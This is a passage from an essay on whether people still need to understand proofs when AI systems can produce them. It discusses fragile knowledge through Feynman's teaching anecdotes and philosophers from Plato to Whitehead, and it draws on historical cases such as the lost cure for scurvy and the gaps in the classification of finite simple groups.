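The difference in style may also be smaller than it looks. The models were told to list everything they used, while Heath often left definitions and axioms unstated. About 68% of the Claude Opus proofs followed the same argument as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited their sources. About 27% took a different route, as did Claude Fable 5.1's proofs for only 34 of the 465 propositions. The high agreement among the Claude Opus runs is not very surprising, because they used the same model and instructions, and there was no second human author to show how much people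 differ. The study also leaves out formal proofs and modern mathematics. It does show a consistent pattern across three models. Even when the researchers counted only citations to other propositions, the AI proofs cited propositions from further back than Heath's did.

Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. He draws on his 1980s thesis about automating the understanding of programs. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a call to a library, in the hope that the shorter version would be easier to understand. An AI system that never introduces a useful definition may have to repeat the same argument many times.

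Length clearly matters, since nobody will ever read 17 million lines. But a shorter proof isn't always clearer. The readable edition of the rewritten Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. A chessboard search can also be very short if the library already contains a search program, but it would explain no more than a longer version. Letovsky allows that size may not be the only criterion.

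He also compares complaints about missing insight to the way people moved the goalposts when computers became good at chess. This seems unfair for mathematics, because mathematicians made the same complaint about the proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, long before AI systems could prove anything difficult.

### The case against reading proofs

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, has come close to the view that people may no longer need to learn from proofs at all. In March 2026 he seemed to take the opposite side. In the blog's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), he wondered what formalising a proof adds besides certainty, and asked whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. The P versus NP question is, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve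 every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, as he explains in the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

By November, Lance was having trouble getting excited about proofs. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, loosely based on a dinner conversation, he admits he only skimmed a new proof in his own field. He says that Lean has verified most of the new theorems, and that he wouldn't be the one to check the details anyway. He thinks people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems. But someone with a related conjecture could now ask ChatGPT to prove it using the old proof.

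Bill also says that proofs give him ideas for questions and student projects. Lance replies that the theorem statements are enough for that, and that AI may soon suggest the projects too. Bill then says he reads for his own enlightenment, as he would read a history book. Lance points out that many people will discuss history with him but very few will discuss an algorithm. They eventually agree that people should still be able to prove simple things, much as children should learn their times tables, and perhaps "a few tougher things as well".

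The dialogue is partly a joke, but its argument is serious. If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad proposes, a person with a good AI system may have nearly all of them, because the two can do together what a mathematician used to do alone. She can ask about a bigger board, a cube or longer pieces, and get a correct answer with a formal proof. She doesn't need to know the colouring argument, just as most calculator users don't need to know how a calculator finds a square root.

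Matrix multiplication is an extreme example of this. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly like n^ω, and computer scientists use the exponent ω to measure the problem's difficulty. In August 2026 Google DeepMind proved that ω is below 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered the bound to 2.25. Gasarch, who follows the field closely, thought that 2.25 might be the best possible value, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. In late November OpenAI proved that it is the best possible for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic.

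Fortnow's argument works best for people who want a particular answer. Many theorems have been useful to people who never read their proofs, and an algorithm can be useful even without a proof. Computational Complexity's *our obsession with proofs* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm that Vijay Vazirani and Silvio Micali published in 1980. Vazirani kept looking for a satisfactory proof of it, and finding one did not make the algorithm faster.

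The argument is weaker for people who don't yet know what to ask. The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true, and argued in 1999 that it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Fortnow could answer that AI systems now invent methods too. But somebody has to decide which ones are worth pursuing, and a person who knows only which boards have coverings is unlikely to think of colouring diagonals. Even if an AI system makes every such suggestion, people will need some understanding to judge the suggestions for themselves. A field may also be worse off later if nobody in it can explain its results.

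### If AI systems can explain well

Much of this dispute assumes that AI systems can find proofs but can't explain them, and that may change. AI systems have already helped Rubinstein write his guide to the Riemann proof, though the guide leaves the hardest part unexplained. A fluent explanation can also be wrong even if the theorem is true, and Tao worries that very smooth writing may hide the difficult steps. But AI systems could still learn to explain their proofs accurately, answer questions and adjust to what each reader knows.

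Thurston wanted people to understand mathematics, and nothing in his argument requires the teacher to be human, so he would have had little reason to object to an AI system explaining proofs. He noted that a specialist can often explain a major theorem to a colleague in minutes, while a paper on the same result may take hours or days to read, because in conversation people can draw pictures and concentrate on what the listener finds difficult. An AI system that could do this for anyone would save much of the time and effort of understanding a proof. Thurston's argument would then still give people a reason to ask for explanations and study them, but much less reason to regret that an AI system had found the proof.

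According to Hamami and Morris, a reader would still have to reproduce the reasoning behind a plan herself. A tutor could show her where the plan branches and give her a hint when she is stuck. If she only reads the finished explanation, she may still be unable to say why anyone would think of colouring the board.

Weatherall and Wolfson consider AI systems that write textbooks, give video lectures and answer questions, a possibility the mathematician Timothy Gowers had urged them to consider. They agree such systems could help as much as a good teacher. But they call AI-generated text "essentially sterile", because the contribution to mathematics is what a mathematician produces by engaging with the text. The same seems true of a paper by a person, which also adds nothing to anyone's understanding until someone reads it. So their argument gives mathematicians a good reason to study proofs,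 but not to prefer human authors.

They also worry that an AI system trained on existing writing would keep producing what mathematicians used to find interesting, while the interests of a healthy field change. They accept that people could correct this with regular feedback, but think the system would still prove theorems for the wrong reasons, without the growing understanding that leads a person from one idea to the next. That might matter to someone who values mathematics as a human activity, but it matters less to a reader who wants to know why a theorem is true, since she can learn from a good argument however it was found.

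If a clear explanation were always available, Fortnow would still have his doubt, and it might even grow. People would have less reason to learn a proof before they needed it, and someone who needed only the answer could skip the explanation. Bill would still want enlightenment, and could get it much more easily.

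## Fragile knowledge and Feynman's complaint

People may not understand a fact even after reading a clear explanation of it. They can memorise the explanation, pass an examination on it, and then fail to recognise the same fact in another form. Feynman called such knowledge fragile and thought it was common even among people who were good at their subjects. He was complaining about it decades before anyone could ask an AI system for a proof.

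### The French curve

A French curve is a piece of plastic with wavy edges, used for drawing smooth lines. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, a book of stories first published in 1985, Feynman (1997) recalls a mechanical drawing class at MIT in which another student picked one up and wondered whether its curves had a special formula. Feynman assured him that they did. The tangent to a curve at a point is the straight line that touches it there and has the same direction. Feynman said that at the lowest point of a French curve, the tangent is always horizontal, no matter how you turn the curve. Soon the whole class was holding up French curves at different angles and laying pencils along the lowest point, excited to find that he was right.

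The joke is that this is true of every smooth curve, and the students had already learned why in calculus. Suppose the curve has height f(x) and its lowest point is at x = a. A line from there to a nearby point on the curve has slope

(f(a + h) − f(a)) / h.

The top of this fraction is never negative, because no point is lower than the lowest one. So the slope is zero or more when the nearby point is to the right (h > 0), and zero or less when it is to the left (h < 0). As h shrinks, the slopes on both sides approach the slope of the tangent, which is the derivative f′(a). The derivative can't be negative or positive, so it is zero, and the tangent is horizontal.

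Turning the curve changes which point is lowest, but the argument works for any lowest point. The parabola y = x², for example, is lowest at x = 0. If we turn it clockwise by 45°, the point that was at (x, x²) moves to height (x² − x)/√2. The derivative is (2x − 1)/√2, which is zero at x = 1/2. Before the turn, the tangent at that point had slope 2x = 1, so it rose at 45°, and the turn made it horizontal.

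This surprised people who had taken calculus, probably because they had learned it as a procedure of taking a formula, differentiating it, setting the result equal to zero and solving for x. In the drawing class there was no formula, and nobody mentioned derivatives. Feynman had also encouraged them to look for something special about the plastic. MathPages' *Feynman, French Curves, and Fragility* explains the result without calculus: if a curve isn't flat at some point, that point can't be the lowest. Some of the students might have seen this if he had asked them to explain their discovery, but he doesn't report asking.

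At Princeton he tried something similar on one of Einstein's assistants. He asked how a rocket carrying a clock should fly so that its clock gets as far ahead as possible of a clock on the ground, if the rocket has to be back when the ground clock shows that an hour has passed. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, clocks run faster higher up but slower when they move fast, so the rocket should go high, but not so high that it has to move too fast. The assistant worked on this for quite a while before he saw that the rocket should move like an object thrown upwards that lands an hour later. According to MathPages, such an object would leave the ground at about 7.6 kilometres per second and rise nearly 5,500 kilometres. Free fall maximises the time on the moving clock. This is a basic principle of the theory, and the assistant must have used it constantly.

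MathPages objects that the question was designed to mislead, because the ground is irrelevant. That objection is only partly fair, since the ground clock determines when the flight must end. But failing to see through a trick at once is weak evidence of poor understanding. MathPages still finds some truth in Feynman's complaint, and reports that people on an internet physics forum also tried to calculate the path without recognising it.

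### Feynman in Brazil

Feynman had a more serious complaint about the teaching he saw in Rio de Janeiro, where he spent a sabbatical from August 1951 to June 1952 (Bassalo, 2019, *Feynman, o Ensino de Física no Brasil e a Cerveja Brasileira*). He taught electricity and magnetism to advanced students, most of whom were going to become teachers. They could answer some questions immediately, but when he asked what seemed to him the same question again, they had no idea.

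Feynman gave his students strips of polaroid, a material that lets through only light whose electric field points in a particular direction. He asked how they could find that direction with a single strip. Nobody knew, so he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside, but this didn't help. Then he asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle. They recited that light reflected from a medium at this angle is completely polarised, and they knew in which direction. They also knew that the tangent of the angle equals the medium's refractive index. For water the index is about 1.33, so the angle is about 53° from the vertical. But they did not connect any of this with the bay until he told them to look at it through the polaroid and turn the strip.

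Feynman concluded that the students had memorised everything without knowing what the words referred to. They didn't realise that "a medium with an index" could mean water. At an oral entrance examination for the engineering school, he heard an excellent candidate calculate how far a sheet of material shifts a ray of light sideways. He then asked the candidate what would happen to the image of something on the table if he viewed it through a book made of glass and tilted the book. The candidate said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He had just calculated the correct answer, a sideways shift, but didn't see that it applied to the glass book.

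Feynman blamed the way the students were taught and examined, not stupidity or laziness. Lecturers dictated definitions, which students copied down word for word and then had to reproduce in examinations. Anyone who asked a question in class was accused of wasting everybody's time, so the students all pretended to understand. People who had passed the examinations then taught others to pass them.

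He also blamed the first-year textbook, whose only experimental results were a table of distances for a ball rolling down a slope, with small experimental errors included. A solid ball rolls with only 5/7 of the acceleration of an object sliding without friction, because some of the energy goes into spinning the ball. The table gave figures for sliding, so nobody could have rolled the ball. The book also defined triboluminescence as the light that crystals emit when crushed. Feynman wanted it to tell students that crushing a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark produces a bluish flash, because then somebody might go home and try it.

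Feynman said all this in a public talk at the end of the academic year. To be fair to the system, he added that two of his students had done well and that he knew a good physicist educated entirely in Brazil. One of the students then said he had been educated in Germany, and the other said something similar. The physicist said he had learned by reading on his own during the war, when the professors were away.

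The story is one visitor's recollection. Feynman was a practised storyteller, and he did not put the same questions to students elsewhere. His own story about MIT suggests that the problem wasn't peculiar to Brazil. According to Revista Brasileira de Ensino de Física, he gave talks in Brazil on physics teaching in 1952 and 1963. In the second, *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (1963), he called the difficulty part of the problem of "teaching anything anywhere".

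Feynman was also more careful about memory in the 1963 talk. He said he was not against memorising, and that it was good, though not essential, to know that 7 × 8 = 56. He objected to teaching only by memorisation. He compared the students to a book whose index has an entry for Brewster's law but none for the sun reflecting on the bay, and asked why anyone would employ such a student when a book needs no food. The students would compare even less well with today's AI systems, which can usually answer both versions of the question.

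### Older versions of the complaint

Plato had already asked what is wrong with a true belief that someone can't explain. In the *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates considers two guides to the town of Larisa. One knows the road, and the other has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about the way. Socrates points out that the second is just as good a guide, and Meno wonders why anyone should value knowledge more highly than correct opinion.

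Socrates replies with the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions are just as valuable while they stay, but they escape from the mind unless they are tied down with "causal reasoning". Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, for philosophy students at MIT, uses a translation that has "an account of the reason why" instead. So Plato accepts that an unexplained truth can be as useful as an explained one, but thinks it doesn't last as long.

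In the *Phaedrus*, part of *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914), Plato is more concerned with questions. The god Theuth offers the invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, who replies that it will make people seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that written words, like figures in a painting, seem alive but can't answer questions. The words only repeat themselves, and they need their author to defend them. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates imagines a man who thinks he is a doctor because he has learned which drugs cause vomiting. A real doctor would ask him which patients should have them, when, and how much. The man's facts may all be correct, but he can't apply them to a patient.

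An AI system can answer questions about what it has written, so Plato's objection to writing doesn't directly apply to it. But his objection to the reader is still relevant, because someone who passes on an AI-written proof may be no more able to defend it than the would-be doctor is to treat anyone.

Descartes came closer to the present dispute. In his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written in the 1620s, he argues that people will never be mathematicians, even if they remember every proof that others have given, unless they can solve problems themselves. He called learning proofs without this ability "historical rather than scientific". Unlike Plato's would-be doctor, who has only a list of drugs, Descartes' reader has the complete reasons for every theorem but still can't solve problems.

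Descartes also suggested a remedy. Suppose a person has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but doesn't yet see how A relates to E. If she relies on remembering each link, forgetting one can break the chain. Descartes advises her to go through the links repeatedly until she can pass from A to E so quickly that she seems to see the whole at once. This is good advice for a page of algebra, and perhaps for a short outline of a very long proof.

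John Locke was harsher about borrowed beliefs. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he wrote that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. The same belief could be knowledge in the person who worked it out and mere opinion in someone who accepted it because of a famous name. Locke cared mainly about where a belief came from. Feynman's main concern was what people could do with it, so a student who could apply a borrowed fact anywhere would have satisfied him.

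Alfred North Whitehead's view is the closest to Feynman's. He described his book on education as a protest against "dead knowledge". He can hardly have been hostile to formal proof, since he had written *Principia Mathematica* with Bertrand Russell, deriving mathematics from logic in minute formal steps. According to Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Whitehead’s Philosophy of Education*, he used "inert ideas" to mean ideas that people receive without using them, testing them or combining them in new ways. A student can understand an idea well and still never think of using it. The term fits the students with the French curves better than "rote learning" does, because they may have understood the theorem when they met it in calculus.

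### Perkins and Martin's novice programmers

In 1986 David Perkins and Fay Martin published *Fragile Knowledge and Neglected Strategies in Novice Programmers*, a study of why beginners found programming so difficult. They wanted to know whether the students lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use what they had.

A written test can't easily separate the two, because a blank answer looks the same in both cases. So an experimenter sat with high-school students in a first-year BASIC course as they worked on programming problems. When a student got stuck, the experimenter began with a general prompt, such as asking what the program needed to do next. If this failed, the experimenter gave a more specific hint, and as a last resort supplied the missing piece. A student who could continue after a general prompt must have already known most of what was needed.

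Perkins and Martin described four kinds of fragile knowledge: missing, inert, misplaced and conglomerated. A simple task illustrates them. Suppose a student has to print five rows of five stars, and has seen this program, which prints one row:

```
10 FOR I = 1 TO 5
20 PRINT "*";
30 NEXT I
```

If the student has never learned that the semicolon keeps the next star on the same line, that knowledge is missing. If he knows how loops work but doesn't think of repeating the whole row until someone asks which part he wants to repeat, his knowledge is inert. It is misplaced if he uses a loop where the program has to make a choice, because loops worked last time. And it is conglomerated if he combines pieces of different commands, as in `IF I = 1 TO 5 THEN PRINT "*"`, which is not valid BASIC.

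They found that general prompts often got the students going again. This suggests that the students often had the knowledge but couldn't recall it when they needed it, as Whitehead would have expected, and that teaching them to prompt themselves might help. The method has a weakness, though, because even a vague question can show a student where to look, and an experimenter who knows the answer may give away more than intended. The study also covered only beginners in one programming language, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among experts.

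Their category of missing knowledge is also a little odd, because someone who has never learned a fact doesn't have fragile knowledge of it. The category does make sense in an account of why a student's knowledge has gaps.

### Three tests for fragility

Together, these examples suggest three ways to test what a person knows:

1. Reword the question. Can she still answer when it doesn't contain the familiar terms?
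2. Change the setting. Can she apply what she knows to a case she hasn't met before?
3. Take away the source. Can she recover the answer without the book, teacher or program that gave it to her?

Her knowledge is fragile if she fails any of these tests because she can't reconstruct what she knows. Someone who understands why the tangent is horizontal at a curve's lowest point should pass all three. She will recognise the fact when Feynman holds up his piece of plastic. She can extend it to the bottom of a smooth bowl, where the surface must be level in every direction. If she forgets the rule, she can work it out again by noticing that if the curve sloped at that point, a nearby point would be lower.

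The condition about reconstruction is needed because some facts can only be looked up. Brock University's *The pleasure of finding things out* sets the French curve story beside another from the same book, in which Feynman took a biology course and had to give a talk on a paper about nerves in cats. He didn't know where the muscles were, so he asked a librarian for a "map of the cat". When he began his talk by naming the muscles, the other students told him they already knew all that. He replied that this was why he could catch up with them so fast after their four years of biology. Without the chart he would soon have forgotten the names, but that would not show that he had failed to understand the paper, because nobody can deduce the name of a muscle.

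A person may be able to answer questions without their sources but not when the wording changes, or the reverse. Feynman's students in Rio didn't need their notes, because they had memorised them, but they couldn't answer a reworded question. Someone with a good AI system can answer almost any rewording and handle new cases, yet may be helpless without it, which is why researchers who study AI users often take the tool away. Whole communities can also lose knowledge when their sources disappear.

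It is harder to say how different the new question may be. The theorems in Euclid's *Elements* are supposed to follow from his starting assumptions, but a person can know the assumptions well and be unable to prove most of the theorems. It would be silly to call her knowledge fragile. So the new question should need roughly the same knowledge as the old one, and not much extra ingenuity. Feynman admitted that his question about the single strip of polaroid took some ingenuity, which is why he gave hints.

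A tester can deal with this by using Perkins and Martin's graded help to measure how much help a person needs, instead of only whether she fails, and treating fragility as a matter of degree. Einstein's assistant needed some time but apparently no hints, so his knowledge was much less fragile than Feynman suggested. The students in Rio made no progress after several hints and had to be told what to do with the polaroid.

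### Ignorance, forgetting, false belief and tacit skill

Fragile knowledge is easy to confuse with other conditions, such as ignorance. Someone who has never heard of Brewster's angle is ignorant of it, and rewording a question about it won't help her, because she has nothing to recall.

A physicist who has forgotten the formula may still be able to derive it from the laws of electromagnetism. Feynman said he had to stop and think about which way the reflected light is polarised, while his students could answer at once from memory. His knowledge was sturdier because it didn't depend on remembering the answer.

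Fragile knowledge can lead to false beliefs, as it probably did when the candidate applied the mirror rule to a tilted piece of glass. But the knowledge itself consists of truths, so every sentence a person recites may be correct, which makes fragile knowledge harder to detect than a false belief.

An angler may have learned to put on polarised sunglasses and tilt her head until the glare disappears and she can see the fish. She has never heard of Brewster and can't explain what the glasses do. Her skill is tacit, meaning that she can use it but not put it into words. It works on an unfamiliar lake, so it isn't fragile in the way that the knowledge of the students was, who could give explanations but not apply them.

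### Whether fragile knowledge is still knowledge

In Plato's *Meno*, a true opinion becomes knowledge only once reasoning has tied it down, so much of what people call fragile knowledge would not be knowledge. Locke would presumably have agreed. But this standard is too strict, because it would rule out everything people have learned only by testimony.

Knowledge also doesn't have to last. A hotel guest knows her room number even if she will have forgotten it by next week. If another guest confidently tells her the wrong number and she believes him, she stops knowing it, but she knew it before. Plato's statues are a good reason to prefer beliefs that last, but a weaker reason to deny that someone knows a thing before she forgets it or is talked out of it.

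What exactly the person knows matters more. The students with the French curves knew that the derivative is zero at a minimum but failed to see a consequence. Everyone fails to see some consequences of what they know, so this doesn't show that they never knew it. The students in Rio are a harder case. In his talk there, Feynman compared them to children in a foreign country who can recite Socrates in perfect Greek without realising that the words mean anything. Such a child may know that the sentence he recites is true, because a good teacher told him so. But he doesn't know what it means, so he doesn't know the fact it expresses. The physics students understood more than that, but perhaps not enough to know that light reflected from water is polarised.

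Many people who heard about the Riemann hypothesis in November were somewhere between these cases. Someone could know that a famous conjecture had turned out to be true without knowing what a zero of the zeta function is or much about prime numbers.

Alpöge knew what the theorem meant, and the computer checks gave him very strong grounds for believing it. To talk him out of it, even a confident critic would have had to explain why so many independent checkers had accepted the file. But he could know the theorem securely and still have only a fragile knowledge of its proof, at least in the parts he had taken from Claude's summary and could not reconstruct.

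## Knowledge that communities lost or could not rebuild

A whole profession's knowledge can be fragile too. In 1911 a naval surgeon on Robert Falcon Scott's second Antarctic expedition lectured his companions on scurvy and favoured the theory that bacteria caused it by making the blood acidic. A hundred years earlier, British sea captains had known that lemon juice prevented scurvy. In a 2010 essay on his blog, Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski explains how the British lost this knowledge.

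### The cure for scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C in the diet and is eventually fatal if untreated. In 1747 James Lind, a ship's surgeon, gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different treatment, and the pair who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. According to the James Lind Library, he gave no reason for choosing those treatments. He also recommended a "rob", a syrup made by heating the juice, without knowing that heat destroys the vitamin.

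Nobody could explain why lemons cured scurvy, and doctors were slow to accept the cure. Lloyd (1963) writes in *The Conquest of Scurvy* that lemons seemed too easy an answer to academic physicians, who preferred theories about the body's humours or the dangers of sea air. But in 1799 the Royal Navy ordered a daily ration of lemon juice on all ships on foreign service. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and a total of two from 1806 to 1810.

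In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, but people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely. Many also thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, so they had reason to expect limes, which are more acidic, to work better. The navy's juice was weaker still because it had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C. When researchers tested samples on animals in 1918, many had no effect.

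For years nobody noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages. Scurvy can take six months to develop, and most sailors now reached fresh food long before that. Then in 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole, and half the men in his sledging party fell ill within five weeks. Some of the men who had stayed on the ship and taken their juice every day also got scurvy.

Two decades later, the doctor Reginald Koettlitz watched the crew of another Arctic ship take their daily lime juice. They lived on preserved meat, and all of them showed signs of scurvy. Two of them died. The members of the expedition who ate fresh polar bear stayed healthy. Fresh meat contains vitamin C, but Koettlitz concluded that scurvy was a kind of food poisoning from tainted meat and that the benefit of lime juice was a delusion. The older view still had defenders. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (May 1900)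 called it "an article of medical faith" that sailors had got scurvy from a lack of vegetables.

Scott took Koettlitz on his first Antarctic expedition and had every tin of meat inspected before anyone ate from it. Scurvy broke out anyway. Fresh seal meat and watercress cured it, so Scott took seal meat instead of preserved meat on his long sledge journey. To save weight, he had it boiled repeatedly, which destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men developed scurvy. Scott had a working cure, but he didn't know which property of the meat made it work.

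The navy had a theory when it lost the cure, but the theory was about acid and made the worse fruit look better. Regular trials on patients would have shown that the lime juice didn't work, even without any knowledge of vitamins, but scurvy had become so rare that hardly anyone was testing the juice. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers happened to find that guinea pigs also get scurvy. This gave scientists a convenient test, and they isolated the vitamin in 1932.

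### Cassava

Other practices have survived for centuries although nobody could explain them. Hundreds of millions of people eat cassava, a root whose bitter varieties release cyanide when cut or crushed. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid before anyone drinks it, and the fibre and starch must stand for two more days before baking.

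In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that a cook could hardly work out from her own experience how to make cassava safe to eat. If she only boiled the roots, they would lose their bitter taste and nobody would fall ill that evening. The remaining cyanide would cause harm over years, and she would have little reason to blame the cassava. Even an intelligent cook would slowly poison her family if she dropped every step that seemed pointless, but she could keep them safe by doing exactly what her mother did.

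People who process cassava usually know more than this story suggests. Farmers in Malawi know that raw bitter roots are poisonous, and some grow them because thieves and animals leave them alone. But they don't need to know the chemistry, because they process cassava constantly, with the same plants and tools, and children learn every step by helping. The navy, by contrast, changed the main ingredient when it hardly needed the cure.

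The method fails when people take the plant elsewhere without learning how to process it, or when they run short of time. Portuguese traders took cassava from Brazil to Africa, often without the full processing method. In Mozambique in 1981, during a drought, more than a thousand people developed konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, after eating bitter cassava that they had not processed for long enough. In what was then Zaire, a new road made it profitable to sell cassava in Kinshasa. Some villages shortened the soaking from about three days to one or two, and konzo followed there too. Learning the chemistry might have helped the Zairean villages, but probably not the hungry people in Mozambique, who had nothing else to eat.

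So unexplained knowledge can last as long as people copy all of it and their circumstances stay the same. People can cite a proved theorem in any circumstances, but research mathematicians keep changing the problem, and then they need to know which parts of the old proof they can safely leave out.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Mathematicians have also had trouble rebuilding knowledge that their predecessors understood very well. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led an Italian school of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Their greatest achievement was a classification of algebraic surfaces, which Enriques had largely completed by 1914.

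The Italian algebraic geometers worked from a huge stock of examples. Castelnuovo recalled that he and Enriques had built many models of surfaces in their imagination and sorted them as if into two display cases, one for the well-behaved surfaces and one for the rest. They tested each new idea on these models. In their published proofs, they often assumed that curves or points were in "general position", meaning that no awkward coincidence occurred. Someone who knew the examples might sense when this assumption was safe, but the geometers rarely wrote down when it was.

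Sometimes the masters themselves were wrong. In 1904 Enriques published a proof of a basic theorem about how curves can move on a surface, and Severi soon gave another. Both proofs had gaps, and the two men argued about them for years. Poincaré proved the theorem in 1910 using methods from analysis, but geometers had no valid algebraic proof until about 1960. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are sharp points like the one where the two halves of a double cone meet. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65 nodes.

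Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, became so unhappy with the Italian school of algebraic geometry's proofs while explaining its results in his book *Algebraic Surfaces* (1935) that he spent much of his career rebuilding the subject on modern algebra. André Weil and Alexander Grothendieck built further foundations, and in the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira and a seminar in Moscow proved the classification of surfaces again.

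Most of the classification was correct, but later mathematicians had no way to tell the sound results from the unsound ones, because only a small group of people had known how to judge them. Severi could certainly have given an expert talk on his 52 nodes, but no sound proof assistant would have accepted the claim.

### The finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry groups. About a hundred mathematicians published its proof in several hundred papers, and very few people ever knew how the whole proof fitted together. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete.

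The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was missing one large case, the quasithin groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them, and specialists considered the case settled, but he never published it and it turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the case in 2004, in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. By then, other mathematicians had relied for some twenty years on a theorem without a full proof. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case omitted because of an old calculation error.

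The theorem survived, but the gaps showed how much the proof depended on a few people's memory of everyone else's work. Gorenstein had begun to rewrite it as a single series of books with Richard Lyons and Solomon. He died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. By 2023 the series had reached ten volumes and still wasn't finished. The writers had limited time, since most people who knew the original papers well had retired or died, and few young mathematicians wanted to spend years learning a proof of something already proved.

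Axiom's formal proof makes this less urgent, because if the definitions are right, nobody has to worry that another manuscript is missing. But a student who wants to know why the proof treats the quasithin groups separately will learn much more from reading Aschbacher and Smith, or talking with one of them, than from reading the code.

### Zittrain's intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain (2019), a law professor at Harvard, uses the title phrase for the future problems caused by relying on answers that work but that nobody can explain. He adapts the idea from programmers, who call the work that a quick fix leaves for later "technical debt". His later chapter with the same title opens with the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. The leaflet states that the drug's mechanism is unknown.

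Zittrain thinks it can be sensible to use a drug before anyone can explain how it works. Scientists often find the explanation later, as they did with aspirin many decades after people started taking it. But he worries about what happens when machine learning supplies many more unexplained answers.

One of his concerns is that people can't predict when an unexplained method will fail. Researchers have altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, and an image classifier then labelled it as guacamole. Debts can also combine. If nobody knows how n drugs work, the only way to find harmful interactions is to test them together, and there are

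n(n − 1)/2

pairs. That is 45 pairs for ten drugs but 4,950 for a hundred, before anyone considers taking three at once. Software can interact too. In 2011 two automated pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a book about flies cost more than $23 million.

Zittrain also expects theory to lose support. If a model gives good answers without an explanation, people may see theorists as unnecessary and stop training them, leaving nobody to find the missing explanations. Whoever owns the model also gains power over those who need its answers. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, he warns of a world "in which we grow dependent on our digital concierges".

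Proved theorems avoid some of these problems. True theorems can't interact harmfully, so mathematicians could combine a thousand unexplained ones without testing a single pair. Zittrain's worry about theorists applies more directly to mathematics. If nobody studies why the theorems are true, soon nobody may be able to, as mathematicians on the finite simple groups project feared for their own subject.

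### Cohn on the debt from AI-generated mathematics

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies the programmers' term to mathematics. He published the essay on Tao's blog in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof.

Cohn starts from the claim that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. He argues that mathematicians cannot simply give other people answers and keep the reasons to themselves, because people who lack the relevant understanding usually ask the wrong question. Answering an engineer's first version of a problem is unlikely to help her most, so applied mathematicians have to work closely with the people they are helping.

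Cohn next argues that nobody can receive understanding passively. A good teacher or book can guide people, but they have to question and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. So a discovery doesn't spread to other mathematicians just because someone has written it down. They have to put in an enormous collective effort to master it, and without that effort it is "just words on a page". Even if Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is valid, he says, it has not had the impact one would hope for, because the community has been unable to absorb it.

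Cohn also sees open problems as part of an exchange. Mathematicians publish them to point others towards promising work, and in return the solver helps everyone understand the solution. He had tried for years to find the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions before Maryna Viazovska did it in 2016. He considers her solution a clear gain for himself because it opened up new work. Within about a week, he, Viazovska and three colleagues adapted her method to 24 dimensions.

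Cohn writes that AI systems are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often produce "math slop", which may be correct and even contain important new ideas but is full of needless complications. People also produce slop in their early drafts, but they try to clean it up. Cleaning up someone else's slop is slow and unpleasant, and it earns less credit than solving the problem did. So whoever posts slop leaves the cleanup to the rest of the field, where few people have a reason to do it.

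Software developers have noticed a related problem. *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (Storey, 2026) describes programmers who work faster with AI but get lost in their own projects. Storey writes that technical debt "lives in the code" while cognitive debt "lives in people". Mathematics can have either kind of debt without the other. A field could have tidy proofs that nobody has studied, or, like the Italian school, people who understood a great deal but published proofs with many gaps.

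Cohn's account of how people learn is convincing, but he goes too far when he calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Even the unexplained Riemann proof settled the many theorems that had assumed the hypothesis. How serious a problem unexplained results leave also depends on how much work it takes to explain them later. The rapid shortening of the Riemann code suggests that AI may help simplify impenetrable proofs as well as produce them, though nobody has yet explained the shorter version.

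### The sphere-packing formalisation

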